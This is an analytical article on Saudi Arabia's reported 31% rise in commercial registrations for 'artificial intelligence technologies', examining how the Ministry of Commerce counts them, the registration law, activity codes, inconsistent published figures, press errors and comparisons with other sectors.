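# Saudi Arabia's 31% rise in AI business registrations

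## What did Saudi Arabia report in November 2026?

Saudi Arabia had 24,693 active commercial registrations for "artificial intelligence technologies" at the end of September 2026, up 31% from 18,846 a year earlier. Both counts come from the Ministry of Commerce, which keeps the country's commercial register, and appeared in November alongside counts for cloud computing, cybersecurity and video games. The fullest account is an Arabic article in the business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, *AI activity registrations in Saudi Arabia grow 31% during 2026* (2026). Five days later, Jambi (2026) reported the same rise in the English-language daily Arab News, in *Saudi Arabia’s AI business registrations surge 31% as digital economy expands*.

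### The register

A commercial registration is an entry in the Saudi commercial register that allows a person or company to trade. Each entry lists its holder's registered lines of business. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce's AI figure counts the entries it places under "artificial intelligence technologies".

In mid-2026, two-thirds of the active registrations on the register belonged to establishments, the ministry's word for a business that has one owner and is not legally separate from that person. Of 1,918,512 active registrations, 1,280,505 belonged to establishments and 638,007 to companies, according to Zawya's *Saudi commercial registrations reach 1.9mln as AI, tourism sectors drive growth*. Al-Eqtisadiah's figures for AI do not separate the two.

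The Saudi Ministry of Commerce's quarterly Business Sector Bulletin gives two kinds of registration figures. Active registrations, which some translations call "existing", are all those in force on a given date. Issued registrations are the new ones that the ministry grants over a period. For the third quarter of 2025, the ministry's *Commerce Issues the Business Sector Bulletin* (2025) gives more than 128,000 issued registrations and a total of more than 1.7 million.

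The number of active registrations grows by less than the number issued, because some registrations also end. The Saudi daily Okaz put the active total at more than 1.89 million for the first quarter of 2026 and more than 1.91 million for the second, with just over 71,000 registrations issued in the second quarter. Even allowing for rounding, the total cannot have risen by more than about 30,000, so about 40,000 registrations or more must have ended during the quarter.

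The 31% is the growth in the total number of AI registrations in force between September 2025 and September 2026, including those of businesses that registered years ago. It does not mean that people founded 31% more AI firms this year than last. For example, if a register of 100 entries loses none and gains 40 in one year and 35 in the next, it grows by 40% and then by 25%, even though fewer entries were added in the second year. The November figures show a net increase of 5,847 AI registrations over twelve months, but not how many new registrations and closures there were. If a business already on the register can add AI to its entry, part of the increase may not come from new businesses.

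### The four activities

The ministry describes all four activities in the November figures as "promising", its label for lines of business that the government wants to expand under Vision 2030, a programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. The ministry also has a part in the programme. Gad (2026), in *Existing commercial registrations in Saudi Arabia surpass 1.8 mn in Q4-25*, calls it a key driver of diversification, through its work to make registrations simpler to obtain and keep. The ministry therefore has an interest in the figures it reports.

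| Registered activity | End of September 2025 | End of September 2026 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence technologies | 18,846 | 24,693 | 5,847 | 31% |
| Cloud computing services | 5,466 | 7,362 | 1,896 | 35% |
| Cybersecurity | 9,238 | 11,274 | 2,036 | 22% |
| Video games | 784 | 981 | 197 | 25% |
| Sum of the four | 34,334 | 44,310 | 9,976 | 29% |

Dividing the increase in AI registrations by the earlier count gives 5,847 / 18,846 = 0.310, or 31%. The same calculation for the bottom row, 9,976 / 34,334 = 0.291, gives the combined 29% in Jambi's report. AI accounts for more than half of the combined total and about 59% of the combined increase, so the 29% largely reflects AI's growth. Cloud computing grew faster, from a much smaller base.

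The sum of 44,310 may be larger than the number of registrations behind it, because a business that registers for both AI and cloud computing would hold one registration but be counted in two rows. Older ministry figures suggest that such overlap is common. *Saudi Commerce Ministry grants over 128K registers in Q3-25* (Gad, 2025) reports that construction accounted for 67,132 of the registrations issued in the third quarter of 2025, or 39%. That percentage implies a total of about 172,000, but the ministry issued only about 128,000 registrations that quarter. Counting a registration once under each of its activities would explain the difference, but so would a reporting mistake.

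The year-earlier counts are also somewhat uncertain, because the ministry's figure for a past date can change. In October 2025, Gad gave 22,290 active logistics registrations for the end of that year's third quarter. Thirteen months later, Al-Eqtisadiah's *Saudi commercial registrations for logistics services grow 35%* (2026) gave 22,097 for the same date, which is less than 1% lower. If the AI count for September 2025 had shrunk by the same proportion, growth measured from the original count would be about 30% instead of 31%.

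The published percentages are also slightly imprecise. Logistics registrations rose by 35.7% and cloud computing registrations by 34.7%, based on the counts Al-Eqtisadiah printed, but both rates were published as 35%. The AI increase was 31.03%, which gives 31% whether it is rounded down or to the nearest whole number.

### A rise already in print

The 31% growth rate reported in November had already appeared on 22 September in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s AI commercial registrations jump 31% amid Year of AI push* (2026), which gave a count of 24,552. (The government had named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence.) The article came out eight days before the quarter ended, so its count must refer to a date before the quarter's end, but it is only 141 lower than the count reported in November.

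*E-commerce registrations grow 25% by the end of the third quarter*, published by the news site Akhbaar24 on 14 October, gave end-of-quarter growth rates of 31% for AI and 35% for cloud computing, along with the count of 981 for video games. By 4 November, all four rates had been published. Al-Eqtisadiah's *1.9 million commercial registrations in Saudi Arabia, and promising sectors expand* (2026), a survey of the whole register, listed them with rounded counts, including about 24,700 for AI. The newspaper's 24 November report gave exact counts for both years. Arab News ran its headline on 29 November, almost ten weeks after it first reported a 31% rise.

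The ministry seems to have released its end-of-September counts one theme at a time in November. Al-Eqtisadiah's *Commercial registrations for manufacturing in Saudi Arabia rise 18%* (2026) covered manufacturing and mining on Tuesday 10 November. Logistics followed on 17 November and the four technology activities on 24 November, both also Tuesdays. The "31%" in reports from September, October and November therefore comes from very nearly the same year-on-year comparison, not from three successive jumps.

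### Two errors in the coverage

The summary of Akhbaar24's *AI registrations grow 31% during 2026*, which the site published on 24 November, gives the AI total as 246 thousand, about ten times the ministry's count of 24,693. Someone probably left out the decimal point in 24.6 thousand, which is 24,693 truncated. The ministry's count is about one in 77 of the roughly 1.9 million entries on the register, while 246 thousand would be about one in eight.

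A second error is to give 240% as the five-year growth of commercial registrations in general. Saudi Gazette (2026) makes this error in an April 2026 article that also correctly reports 240% as the growth of AI registrations, from 5,762 in 2021 to 19,600 at the end of 2025. Al Riyadh Daily's *Commerce Ministry Reports Significant Growth in Business Sector for Q1 2026* repeats the claim in almost the same words. Both articles draw on the ministry's bulletin for the first quarter of 2026, and Okaz's account of that bulletin applies the 240% to AI registrations alone.

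Arithmetic also rules out 240% growth for the whole register. To reach 1.89 million at that rate, it would have started from about 556,000 entries. But establishments alone must have numbered more than 1.1 million at the start, because they rose by only 10% over the same period, to 1.27 million. The two English articles also misreport the 1.27 million as the number of establishments in the media sector, when it is the total for all sectors.

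### One ministry, and mostly one publisher

The number of outlets that carried the 31% figure adds little to its reliability. Akhbaar24 names the Saudi Research and Media Group as its publisher, Al-Eqtisadiah's website carries the group's logo, and Arab News belongs to the same group. Every report in the sequence from 22 September to 29 November therefore came from one media company and repeated one ministry's counts. Okaz and Saudi Gazette also used that ministry's bulletins. The outlets' agreement shows that journalists copied the ministry's number accurately, except for one who dropped the decimal point, but it provides no independent check on how the ministry arrived at the number.

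## How does a business come to be counted under AI?

A business is counted under AI when its owner enters "artificial intelligence technologies" on its commercial registration. The owner picks this activity from an official list and can pick others alongside it. The Commercial Register Law does not require the owner to show that anyone in the business can build or run an AI system. The count can therefore include both a new company that trains language models and a building contractor that has traded for twenty years.

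The Law, which replaced one from 1995, took effect on 3 April 2025, as LexisNexis' *News developments* (2025) reported. Both counts behind the 31% figure, for September 2025 and September 2026, therefore came after the change. But some of the new rules take a year or more to affect a given registration, so they were still taking effect across the register between the two dates.

### From application to registration

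The *Commercial Register Law* (2024), in the official English translation from the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, requires every merchant, whether a person or a company, to register. The Ministry of Commerce may exempt some categories. The applicant files electronically, giving their name, address and ID number, along with the business's trade name, legal form, capital, managers and main address. The ministry can ask for further data in its Implementing Regulations, the detailed rules that accompany the law. The registrar, the office that keeps the register, has ten days to decide on a complete application, or longer in certain cases. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the applicant has 60 days to appeal to the ministry.

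Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia's recently issued Regulations of the Commercial Registration Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the owner first reserves a trade name, either in Arabic or in English with an Arabic transliteration. The registrar decides within 10 days, or 30 if another agency has to approve, and holds the name for 60 days. The registrar rejects a name that differs from an existing one by a single letter or has the same letters in another order. The Law's list of application data includes no comparable test of whether the applicant can do the work.

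The Law leaves fees to the Regulations. For example, owners pay 100 riyals (about $27) to turn a branch registration into a main one, according to Almadani Law's *Unified Commercial Register in Saudi Arabia*. They do this online through the platform of the Saudi Business Center, a government office that handles the paperwork of starting and running a business.

The center, now renamed the Saudi Competitiveness and Business Center, set up 46,900 companies and registered 86,800 establishments in the first half of 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Business Sector Surges with 46,900 New Companies* (2026). That is 133,700 new businesses, or about 740 a day. At that volume, officials probably could not interview each founder about the activities listed on the form.

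Under Article 12 of the Law, the registrar is not responsible for the correctness of the data that a merchant submits. The deterrent is a fine of up to 50,000 riyals for incorrect data. Clyde & Co give a lower range, 500 to 10,000 riyals, for violations in the Regulations' penalty table, which include providing misleading or incorrect information. The committee that reviews violations may issue a warning instead. It is doubtful that an unused activity counts as incorrect data. The Law describes the trade name as the one under which the merchant "intends to engage" in business, and an owner who meant to sell AI services but never found a customer has not obviously misinformed anyone.

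Foreign investors must provide more evidence. The Saudi Ministry of Investment's *Investor Guide* (2025) requires a certified copy of the foreign company's registration at home, its financial statements for the last fiscal year, and anything else required for its type of activity. The first two documents are evidence that a business already exists, but not that it works in AI.

### What the AI activity covers

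The official list is the National Classification for Economic Activities, which the General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT) adapted from the United Nations' International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC). The UN system gives each class of business a four-digit code, and the Saudi version subdivides those classes. The ministry began introducing the list in July 2015, when it included more than 2,800 activities, according to Amlak's *Authorize the issuance of commercial registries for online commerce*. It became the approved classification for government bodies on 1 January 2018, according to GASTAT's *The National Classification for the Economic Activities (ISIC4)* (2021).

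"Artificial intelligence technologies" has the code 620113 in BATIC's *MISA Activity List*, a law firm's copy of the investment ministry's list for foreign investors. The list's Arabic name for the activity, تقنيات الذكاء الاصطناعي, also appears in Okaz's report of the Ministry of Commerce's AI count for 2025, so the ministry is very probably counting registrations that carry this code. The first four digits, 6201, are the class for computer programming activities, and the last two are a Saudi addition.

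The name alone does not specify how much AI work a business must do. GASTAT's descriptions of neighbouring codes in the same class are broad. Robotics technologies (620106) covers hardware assembly, programming, business development, technical services, and device and server setup. Virtual reality (620108) covers design, spare parts, applications and "all tasks related to" virtual and augmented reality. If GASTAT defines AI as broadly, a shop that installs another company's chatbot would qualify, as would a laboratory that trains its own models.

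Several kinds of work close to AI have codes of their own:

| Code | Activity |
|---|---|
| 620102 | Designing and programming special software |
| 620105 | Autonomous vehicle technologies |
| 620106 | Robotics technologies |
| 620111 | Application development |
| 620115 | Fintech solutions |
| 620213 | ICT consultancy |
| 631113 | Big data technologies and data science |
| 631125 | Registration to provide cloud computing services |

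The AI category overlaps especially closely with data science. GASTAT's description of code 631113 includes analysing, extracting and classifying data, which is much of what machine-learning firms do for their clients. Such a firm could register only under data science and be left out of the AI count. A bank or hospital that uses AI in its own work would also be left out, unless its owner had registered AI as an additional activity. The count can also include businesses that do no AI work.

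### Whether AI needs a licence

Some activities require permission from a specialised regulator. For instance, *The National Classification for the Economic Activities ISIC4*, the Saudi Food and Drug Authority's list of the activities it oversees, classes frozen-food warehouses as medium risk and assigns them a warehouse licence. The regulator, as well as the registrar, then has a reason to look at the premises. Clyde & Co note that the registrar must coordinate with licensing authorities over such activities.

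The AI technologies activity seems to have no equivalent. In BATIC's list, a foreign investor who wants to register for it needs a "services investment license", the same category as for hotels and coffee shops, whereas ICT consultancy falls under a professional licence. In July 2026, the technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published its *Awareness Guide to AI Adoption in Technology Companies* (2026), but the guide is explicitly non-binding and leaves companies responsible for following any other rules that apply to them. An AI product for a regulated field, such as medicine, may still need that field's approval, but this would be a condition on the product, and a business could register the AI activity long before it had a product to approve.

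### Several activities on one registration

Article 9 of the Law allows a merchant to register various activities "even if such activities are not related to each other". The merchant needs only one registration for all of them. An existing business can also add AI later by updating its entry, which the Law requires within 15 days of any change in the registered data. A company may also have to amend its articles of association if they do not already allow the new activity.

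Those articles can cover a very wide range of activities. In April 2026 Saleh Abdulaziz Al Rashed & Sons Co. (2026) published a comparison of its current and proposed articles, which lists "artificial intelligence technologies" among well over a hundred business objects, including quarrying, road construction, dialysis centres, ice cream vans, pet exhibitions and the washing of the dead for burial. Articles of association set out what a company may do, and its entry on the register could be shorter. But if the entry listed the same activities, and the ministry counted a registration once under each, this one company would add one to the totals for AI, cybersecurity, virtual reality and logistics.

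The ministry's breakdown for the third quarter of 2025 does not prove that it counts this way. The two sector counts in Gad's report, 67,132 for construction and 25,142 for wholesale and retail, fit within the total of about 128,000. The only mismatch is with construction's published share of 39%, which would require a total of about 172,000.

The regional figures show no such excess. Riyadh, the Eastern Province and Makkah received 90,633 registrations between them, which Gad puts at 70% of the total, implying about 129,000 overall. A business with one registered address but several activities would produce this difference, because it would be counted once by region but several times by sector.

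However, a simpler explanation is that someone may have attached Riyadh's percentage to construction by mistake. Riyadh's share, 49,733 out of about 128,000, is also 39%. Construction's share would then be 52%, and nothing in the breakdown would exceed the total. It would still be odd if more than half of all new businesses were mainly builders, but less odd if more than half listed some kind of building work among other things. Even so, the breakdown is weaker evidence of multiple counting than the 172,000 figure suggests.

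The same bulletin also lists 10,492 active registrations for virtual and augmented reality at the end of September 2025, according to Gad, compared with 9,238 for cybersecurity. Saudi Arabia is unlikely to have had more businesses specialising in virtual reality than in cybersecurity. Many software firms had probably selected several neighbouring codes, and the ministry counted them under each.

If so, the AI count measures something different from an ordinary industry statistic. Statisticians using the classification place each business under its main economic activity, as GASTAT explains, so that the industries add up to the whole economy. A contractor with AI as its fortieth activity would be a construction business in those statistics and an AI registration in the ministry's count.

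### How the 2025 law affects the count

Registrations used to have an expiry date, and the owner had to renew them. Under the new Law, the certificate no longer has an expiry date, according to *Emphasizing on the Implementation of the Provisions of the Commercial Register Law*, a circular from the Saudi central bank (SAMA). Instead, the merchant confirms once a year that the data on the register are correct.

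The owner confirms that the registered data is correct, so an owner with no customers can truthfully confirm a name, an address and a list of activities and keep the registration in force. Article 13 allows an owner who closes down to ask the registrar to strike off the registration, but does not require it. If the owner does not ask, the registration stays until the owner misses a confirmation and the deadlines pass.

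Under those deadlines, a business can stay on the register long after it closes. If an owner confirms the data on 1 January 2026 and stops trading the next day, the next confirmation is due on 1 January 2027. The registrar suspends the registration if nothing arrives within 90 days, after giving 14 days' notice, so the suspension would start around the beginning of April 2027 and last a year. The registration would therefore stay unsuspended for about fifteen months after the business closed, and some kind of entry would remain on the register for about twenty-seven months.

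After that year, the registrar strikes off an establishment. Saudi Gazette reported automatic deletion without distinguishing between legal forms, but Article 15 prescribes it only for businesses that are not companies. A company, or the branch of a foreign company, instead loses the right to have the suspension lifted, and the ministry may then demand that the owners dissolve it or may ask a court to do so. A dormant company can therefore stay on the register longer than a dormant establishment.

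These entries inflate the AI count if the ministry includes suspended registrations, because the count then contains businesses it has not heard from for more than a year. The word "active" suggests that the ministry leaves them out, but the alternative translation, "existing", would cover them. If it does leave them out, a healthy business drops out of the count when its owner forgets to file the confirmation, and returns when the owner files it and pays the fees and the fine.

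This second possibility could affect the 31% figure. For a confirmation due on the day the Law took effect, the 90 days ended on 2 July 2025. The first suspensions under the new system could therefore have come only weeks before the September 2025 count. If many owners missed that first deadline and confirmed later, the 2025 count was too low, and part of the growth since then comes from businesses that had been trading all along.

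Roughly 40,000 or more registrations ended in the second quarter of 2026. Most of them must have ended in some way other than a strike-off under the Law, because a year's suspension that began in July 2025 could not lead to a strike-off before July 2026. Owners may have closed them voluntarily, the ministry may have removed entries that had lapsed under the old law, or it may stop counting a registration once the registrar suspends it.

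Branches are another source of change. A business used to need a separate registration for each branch. According to Clyde & Co, a single national registration now covers all of a business's branches and activities. Businesses have until 3 April 2030 to bring their old branch registrations into line, according to Almadani Law. Saudi Gazette reported three ways to do this: transferring an establishment's branch registration to another party as a main registration, transferring it to a new company, or cancelling it and moving its assets and activities to the main registration.

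The choice can affect the AI count if the ministry includes branch registrations in its totals. Suppose a trading company lists AI on its branch registration but not on its main one. If it cancels the branch registration and moves the activity to the main one, the AI count stays the same but the register shrinks by one, so AI's share rises slightly. If both registrations listed AI, the AI count falls by one. Turning the branch into a separate company keeps both entries. The amount of AI work need not change in any of these cases.

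The unified national number could have a similar effect. According to SAMA, it has replaced the old commercial registration numbers as a business's only identifier. If the ministry switched from counting registrations to counting unified numbers, a business and its branches would be counted as one entry in the statistics.

The branch rules tend to lower the count or leave it unchanged, and the end of fixed expiry dates may raise it. Listing multiple activities on one registration could have a larger effect than either, because owners could add AI to the roughly 1.9 million registrations active in mid-2026. If one in 330 existing businesses had added it, that would account for the year's entire net increase in AI registrations.

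### An invented example

In this made-up example, 100 businesses have AI on their registrations at the start of a year. All 100 are trading, and 12 of them close during the year. At the end there are 131 AI registrations, a rise of 31%. The table shows three ways to reach that total.

| | Mostly new firms | Mostly existing firms | Dormant firms remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI registrations at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
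| New firms that register for AI | +40 | +8 | +19 |
| Existing firms that add AI | +3 | +35 | +12 |
| Closed firms that leave the register | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| **AI registrations at the end** | **131** | **131** | **131** |
| Closed firms still on the register | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Firms still trading | 131 | 131 | 119 |

In the left column, founders started 40 businesses with AI among their activities, and the rise comes mainly from new firms. In the middle column, they started only 8, and most of the increase comes from 35 already registered businesses that updated their entries, perhaps because they had begun to sell AI services or thought they might. In the right column, the 12 businesses that closed are all still registered, and the number trading has grown by 19%.

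A real year would mix all three, along with suspensions and branch changes. The ministry's published total corresponds to the bold row, which is the same in every column.

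## Is the growth speeding up or slowing down?

The growth rate of AI registrations has slowed, from about 43% in 2023 to 31% in the year to September 2026. But the number added each year has kept rising, from about 3,100 to about 5,800. *Saudi AI company registrations triple in four years*, a Middle East AI News newsletter article, described growth as accelerating every year up to 2025. That is true of the yearly additions but not of the growth rate, which peaked in 2023.

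### The counts since 2021

The ministry published its year-end counts for 2021 to 2025 together in April 2026, in its first-quarter Business Sector Bulletin. Saudi Gazette rounded most of them, while Middle East AI News gave fuller figures. The June 2026 count comes from Akhbaar24's *AI registrations rise 33% and cloud computing 42%*, and the September count comes from Al-Eqtisadiah's November report.

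| Date | AI registrations | Added in the previous 12 months | Growth in the previous 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 5,762 | – | – |
| End of 2022 | 7,262 | 1,500 | 26% |
| End of 2023 | about 10,366 | about 3,100 | 43% |
| End of 2024 | 14,585 | about 4,200 | 41% |
| End of 2025 | 19,638 | 5,053 | 35% |
| End of June 2026 | 22,591 | about 5,600 | 33% |
| End of September 2026 | 24,693 | 5,847 | 31% |

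Saudi Gazette's rounded counts give yearly growth of 25%, 43%, 42% and 34%, all within about one percentage point of the rates in the table, so rounding makes little difference. Akhbaar24 reported the 33% growth rate for June 2026, which implies about 17,000 registrations a year earlier and about 5,600 added over the year.

The table has no row for the end of March 2026 because press accounts of the first-quarter bulletin give only the end-of-2025 total for AI, though they give a new count for e-commerce (45,669, according to SceneNow's *KSA AI Commercial Registrations Increase by 240% in Last Five Years*). If AI registrations rose steadily from December to June, there were about 21,100 at the end of March.

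The 240% growth in the headline of Ismail (2026), *Saudi AI Sector sees 240% growth in commercial registrations in Q1-2026*, took place over the four years to the end of 2025, an average of about 36% a year. The headline could give the impression that registrations more than tripled in three months.

### How the rate can fall while additions rise

The growth rate is the year's additions divided by the count at the start of the year, so it falls whenever additions grow more slowly than that count.

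In 2025, the register gained 5,053 AI registrations, 20% more than in 2024. But it began the year with 14,585, which was 41% more than at the start of 2024. The growth rate therefore fell from 41% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The register would have needed about 6,200 additions in 2025 to match the 43% growth of 2023.

Since 2023, the number of AI registrations added each year has risen, but the percentage growth rate has fallen. The total has therefore grown faster than a straight line but more slowly than an exponential curve, which would require a constant growth rate.

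For registrations to rise another 31% by September 2027, the register would have to add about 7,700. If it added 5,847 again, the same number as the year before, growth would slow to 24%.

The latest fall in the rate, from 33% in June to 31% in September, is weak evidence of a continuing slowdown because the two twelve-month periods share nine months, from October 2025 to June 2026. The later period only replaces the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026.

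### The quarterly figures

Quarterly figures seem to show a sharp acceleration. AI registrations rose by about 800 in the last quarter of 2025 (750 if the year-end count is rounded to 19,600) and by about 2,100 in the third quarter of 2026.

| Period | Net increase in AI registrations |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | about 1,900 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about 800 |
| First half of 2026 | about 2,950, or 1,480 a quarter |
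| Third quarter of 2026 | about 2,100 |

However, the increase was already about 1,900 in the third quarter of 2025. That estimate could be off by about 100 either way because it depends on the June 2025 count implied by the 33% growth rate. Comparing the two third quarters avoids most seasonal effects and shows that the increase grew by between 6% and 17%. As a share of the total at the start of the quarter, the increase fell from about 11% to 9%.

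The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the least certain, because the ministry has given two different counts for the end of that year. In April 2026, Okaz reported the ministry's figures for Vision 2030 sectors, which included 19,042 AI registrations in 2025 and 14,163 in 2024. Both are about 3% below the counts in the five-year series. Yearly growth is 34% or 35%, depending on which pair is used, but the lower 2025 count would reduce the fourth-quarter increase to about 200 registrations.

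The ministry may have taken the lower counts earlier. Arab News' *Saudi Vision 2030 sectors fuel company growth as 192k firms register* (2026) reported the 19,042 figure on 7 January, so officials may have compiled it before the year ended. At 2025's average pace of 14 additions a day, the gap of about 600 equals about six weeks of growth. A six-week shift has little effect on yearly growth if it applies to both years' counts, but it can move hundreds of registrations from one quarter to the next.

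The weak fourth quarter could also be seasonal, but registrations overall show no regular pattern to compare it with. The ministry issued 160,539 registrations of all kinds in the last quarter of 2024, according to Sharikat Mubasher. Arab News' *Saudi commercial registrations reach 1.89m as 71k new businesses launch in Q1* (2026) gives 154,638 for the first quarter of 2025 but about 71,000 for the first quarter of 2026.

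A general slump in business registrations did not cause the weak growth in AI registrations in the fourth quarter of 2025. The ministry issued about 123,000 registrations in total that quarter, only slightly fewer than the 128,000 in the quarter before, while the net increase in AI registrations fell by more than half. It would take several more years of quarterly AI counts to tell a seasonal dip from a difference in counting dates.

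### Older counts that do not fit

The ministry's earlier figures conflict with the series in the first table. *Saudi tech sector surges with spike in AI and Cloud service registrations* (Arab News, July 2024) reported 8,948 AI registrations for the second quarter of 2024, up 53% from 5,820. Yet the ministry's 2026 series shows about 10,366 at the end of 2023, six months earlier.

The counts for mid-2023 and mid-2025 have the same problem. Argaam's *Commercial registers for AI technologies up 34% in Q2* (2025) gives the 2025 count and a new, higher figure for mid-2024.

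| Date of count | Earlier publication | Later publication | 2026 series, previous December |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2023 | 5,820 | – | 7,262 |
| End of June 2024 | 8,948 | about 10,700 | about 10,366 |
| End of June 2025 | 14,409 | about 17,000 (implied) | 14,585 |

Each figure in the "earlier publication" column is lower than the count for the previous December. If both sets of figures were right, the number of AI registrations would have fallen in the first half of three consecutive years, including by 20% in 2023, and risen sharply in each second half. That is very unlikely, because the number rose by 15% in the first half of 2026, and the ministry's later figures for mid-2024 and mid-2025 are 18% to 20% higher than its earlier ones.

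One possible explanation is that the older figures count registrations issued during a quarter, not the total. Arab News described the 8,948 that way, and Argaam used similar wording for 2025. But the Saudi Ministry of Commerce's *474,000 active commercial registrations for establishments are owned by youth* (2025) presents 14,409 as the level AI registrations reached after a 34% increase. If 14,409 were the number issued in one quarter, AI would have made up about 18% of the roughly 80,000 registrations of all kinds issued that quarter.

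The 2024 figure is very probably also a total. Al Riyadh Daily's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Quarterly Business Sector Bulletin* reports the e-commerce figure from the same bulletin as a total at the end of the quarter. Zawya's account of that bulletin calls the 8,948 registrations, without saying they were newly issued.

Late data from a single region cannot explain the conflict either, because whatever raised the later figures affected Riyadh, Makkah and the Eastern Province about equally. From the figures published in July 2024 to those published in July 2025, the AI count rose by 62%, 57% and 60% respectively. The ministry's own growth rate for the country over those twelve months was 34%.

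The ministry probably changed how it counts registrations for other activities too. Arab News reported 336 registrations for electronic games in mid-2024, up 29% in a year, while Okaz reported 616 for the end of 2024. That would be a rise of 83% in six months, followed by only 32% over all of 2025. A change in counting would explain the jump better than a brief boom in games companies.

The ministry may have changed which registrations or activity codes it counts under each name. Its July 2025 release lists 8,260 registrations for "electronic game development", but three months later it counted 784 for "video games". At least in English translation, similar names can refer to categories of very different sizes.

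Another possibility is that the ministry reconstructs past totals from the current register. Suppose a construction company registered in 2015 and added AI to its entry in early 2026. A count made in July 2025 would leave it out. But if officials later counted all current AI registrations issued before July 2025, they would include it, because its registration dates from 2015. Past totals would then rise each time existing businesses added AI.

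The cybersecurity figures are evidence against this second explanation. In October 2025, Gad reported the ministry's count for September 2025 as 9,238, and that count was unchanged in the November 2026 figures. It would probably have changed if officials had reconstructed it from the current register.

Neither the Saudi Ministry of Commerce's *MC Releases Business Sector Report for Q4 2023* (2024) nor its *Ministry of Commerce Issues Q2 2025 Business Sector Bulletin* (2025) mentions a revision or a new definition, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

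The unchanged cybersecurity count suggests that the ministry used the same method in September 2025 and September 2026. If so, the discrepancy does not affect the 31% figure. However, it makes comparisons between counts from different publications misleading. For example, the 22,591 published in July 2026 is 57% higher than the 14,409 published in July 2025, but the ministry's own comparison gives growth of 33%.

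Based only on figures that the ministry published together, AI registrations grew by 53% (about 3,100) in the year to June 2024, 34% (about 3,700) in the year to June 2025 and 33% (about 5,600) in the year to June 2026. The older figures give different totals from the 2026 series, but they also show the growth rate falling and the number added each year rising.

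## Is AI growing faster than the rest of the register?

AI registrations grew by 31% in the year to September 2026, about four times as fast as the whole register, which grew by roughly 8%. But nine other activities that the Ministry of Commerce announced grew faster than AI, including road freight and tourist lodges, which each grew by 52%. Every activity the ministry announced grew faster than the register as a whole.

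### The size of the register

The register held 1,918,512 active registrations at the end of June 2026, according to Zawya. The totals for both Septembers are less precise. For September 2025, the Saudi Ministry of Commerce gave only "more than 1.7 million". Gad reports that the total then rose by 4.2% to more than 1.86 million in December, which implies about 1.79 million in September.

Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) put the total at about 1.9 million registrations in November 2026. If the register grew as slowly in the third quarter as in the previous two, it held about 1.94 million registrations at the end of September, 8% more than a year earlier. If it did not grow at all in the third quarter, the yearly increase was 7%.

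| End of | Active registrations | Net increase in the quarter | Issued in the quarter | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 1.71 million | – | over 80,000 | 1.0% |
| September 2025 | about 1.79 million | about 75,000 | over 128,000 | 1.05% |
| December 2025 | over 1.86 million | about 75,000 | 123,000 | 1.05% |
| March 2026 | about 1.89 million | about 25,000 | about 71,000 | – |
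| June 2026 | 1,918,512 | under 30,000 | over 71,000 | 1.18% |
| September 2026 | about 1.94 million (estimate) | – | – | 1.27% |

*The Birth of Business in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a report by the accounting-software company Qoyod, gives the June 2025 total and growth of 12% in the year to June 2026. *Saudi Ministry of Commerce issues over 70K registers in Q1-26* (Gad, 2026) gives the March 2026 increase and a quarterly growth rate of 1.3%.

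Yearly growth across the whole register fell from 12% in June 2026 to about 8% in September, while growth in AI registrations fell only from 33% to 31%. AI's lead over the register therefore widened.

AI's share of the register rose from about 1.05% to about 1.3% over the year. The whole register grew by 8%, and at that rate AI registrations would have risen by about 1,500 instead of 5,847. The share seems to have risen entirely in 2026, because AI and the register both grew by 4.2% in the last quarter of 2025, but the timing is uncertain because the ministry has published two different AI counts for the end of 2025.

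The gap is much wider over a longer period. AI registrations grew by 240% in four years. Okaz reports that over five years establishments grew by 18%, to 1.28 million, and limited liability companies by 173%, to 612,000. Together, these two groups, which make up nearly all of the register, grew by about 45%. The lower rates in the ministry's previous bulletin imply combined growth of about 33%.

### Growth in other activities

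The table compares AI with other activities at the end of September. Most counts come from Al-Eqtisadiah's reports on logistics and manufacturing and its November survey of the register. The e-commerce counts are from Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi E-commerce Registrations Rise 25% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 2025 figures marked "about" are calculated from the 2026 count and the published growth rate.

| Activity or sector | September 2025 | September 2026 | Published growth |
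|---|---|---|---|
| Road freight | 68,697 | 104,612 | 52% |
| Tourist lodges | about 11,900 | about 18,100 | 52% |
| Storage in ports and customs or free zones | 6,228 | 9,111 | 46% |
| Making and assembling car engines and parts | 832 | 1,207 | 45% |
| Logistics services | 22,097 | 29,992 | 35% |
| Making solar panels and parts | 1,270 | 1,700 | 33% |
| Tour guides | – | – | 33% |
| Tour organising | about 9,100 | about 12,000 | 32% |
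| **Artificial intelligence technologies** | **18,846** | **24,693** | **31%** |
| Transport and storage (whole sector) | 141,180 | 185,554 | 31% |
| Managing tourist accommodation | about 16,000 | about 20,600 | 29% |
| E-commerce | 41,682 | 52,259 | 25% |
| Manufacturing (whole sector) | 215,697 | 255,188 | 18% |
| Conferences and exhibitions | about 28,300 | about 32,500 | 15% |
| Mining and quarrying (whole sector) | 11,263 | 12,831 | 13% |
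| **Whole register** | **about 1.79 million** | **about 1.94 million** | **about 8% (estimate)** |

Al-Eqtisadiah describes the lodge figures as more recent than the others, so they may refer to a slightly later date.

Small activities can easily reach high growth rates. Car engine registrations grew by 45% with an increase of only 375. Road freight also grew faster than AI, but this is harder to attribute to a small base because it started with more than three times as many registrations as AI. It added 35,915 registrations, about six times AI's increase.

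On 22 September, Arab News described AI's 31% as "the fastest growth in Vision 2030 sectors". That was already wrong according to the ministry's June figures, in which cloud computing grew by 42% and AI by 33%. By the end of September, cloud computing and the eight activities above AI in the table had all grown faster. The ministry presents the growth in industrial activities as serving Vision 2030, and logistics has long been on its list of promising activities. The claim is also wrong when comparing whole sectors, because transport and storage grew slightly faster than AI (31.4% compared with 31.0%).

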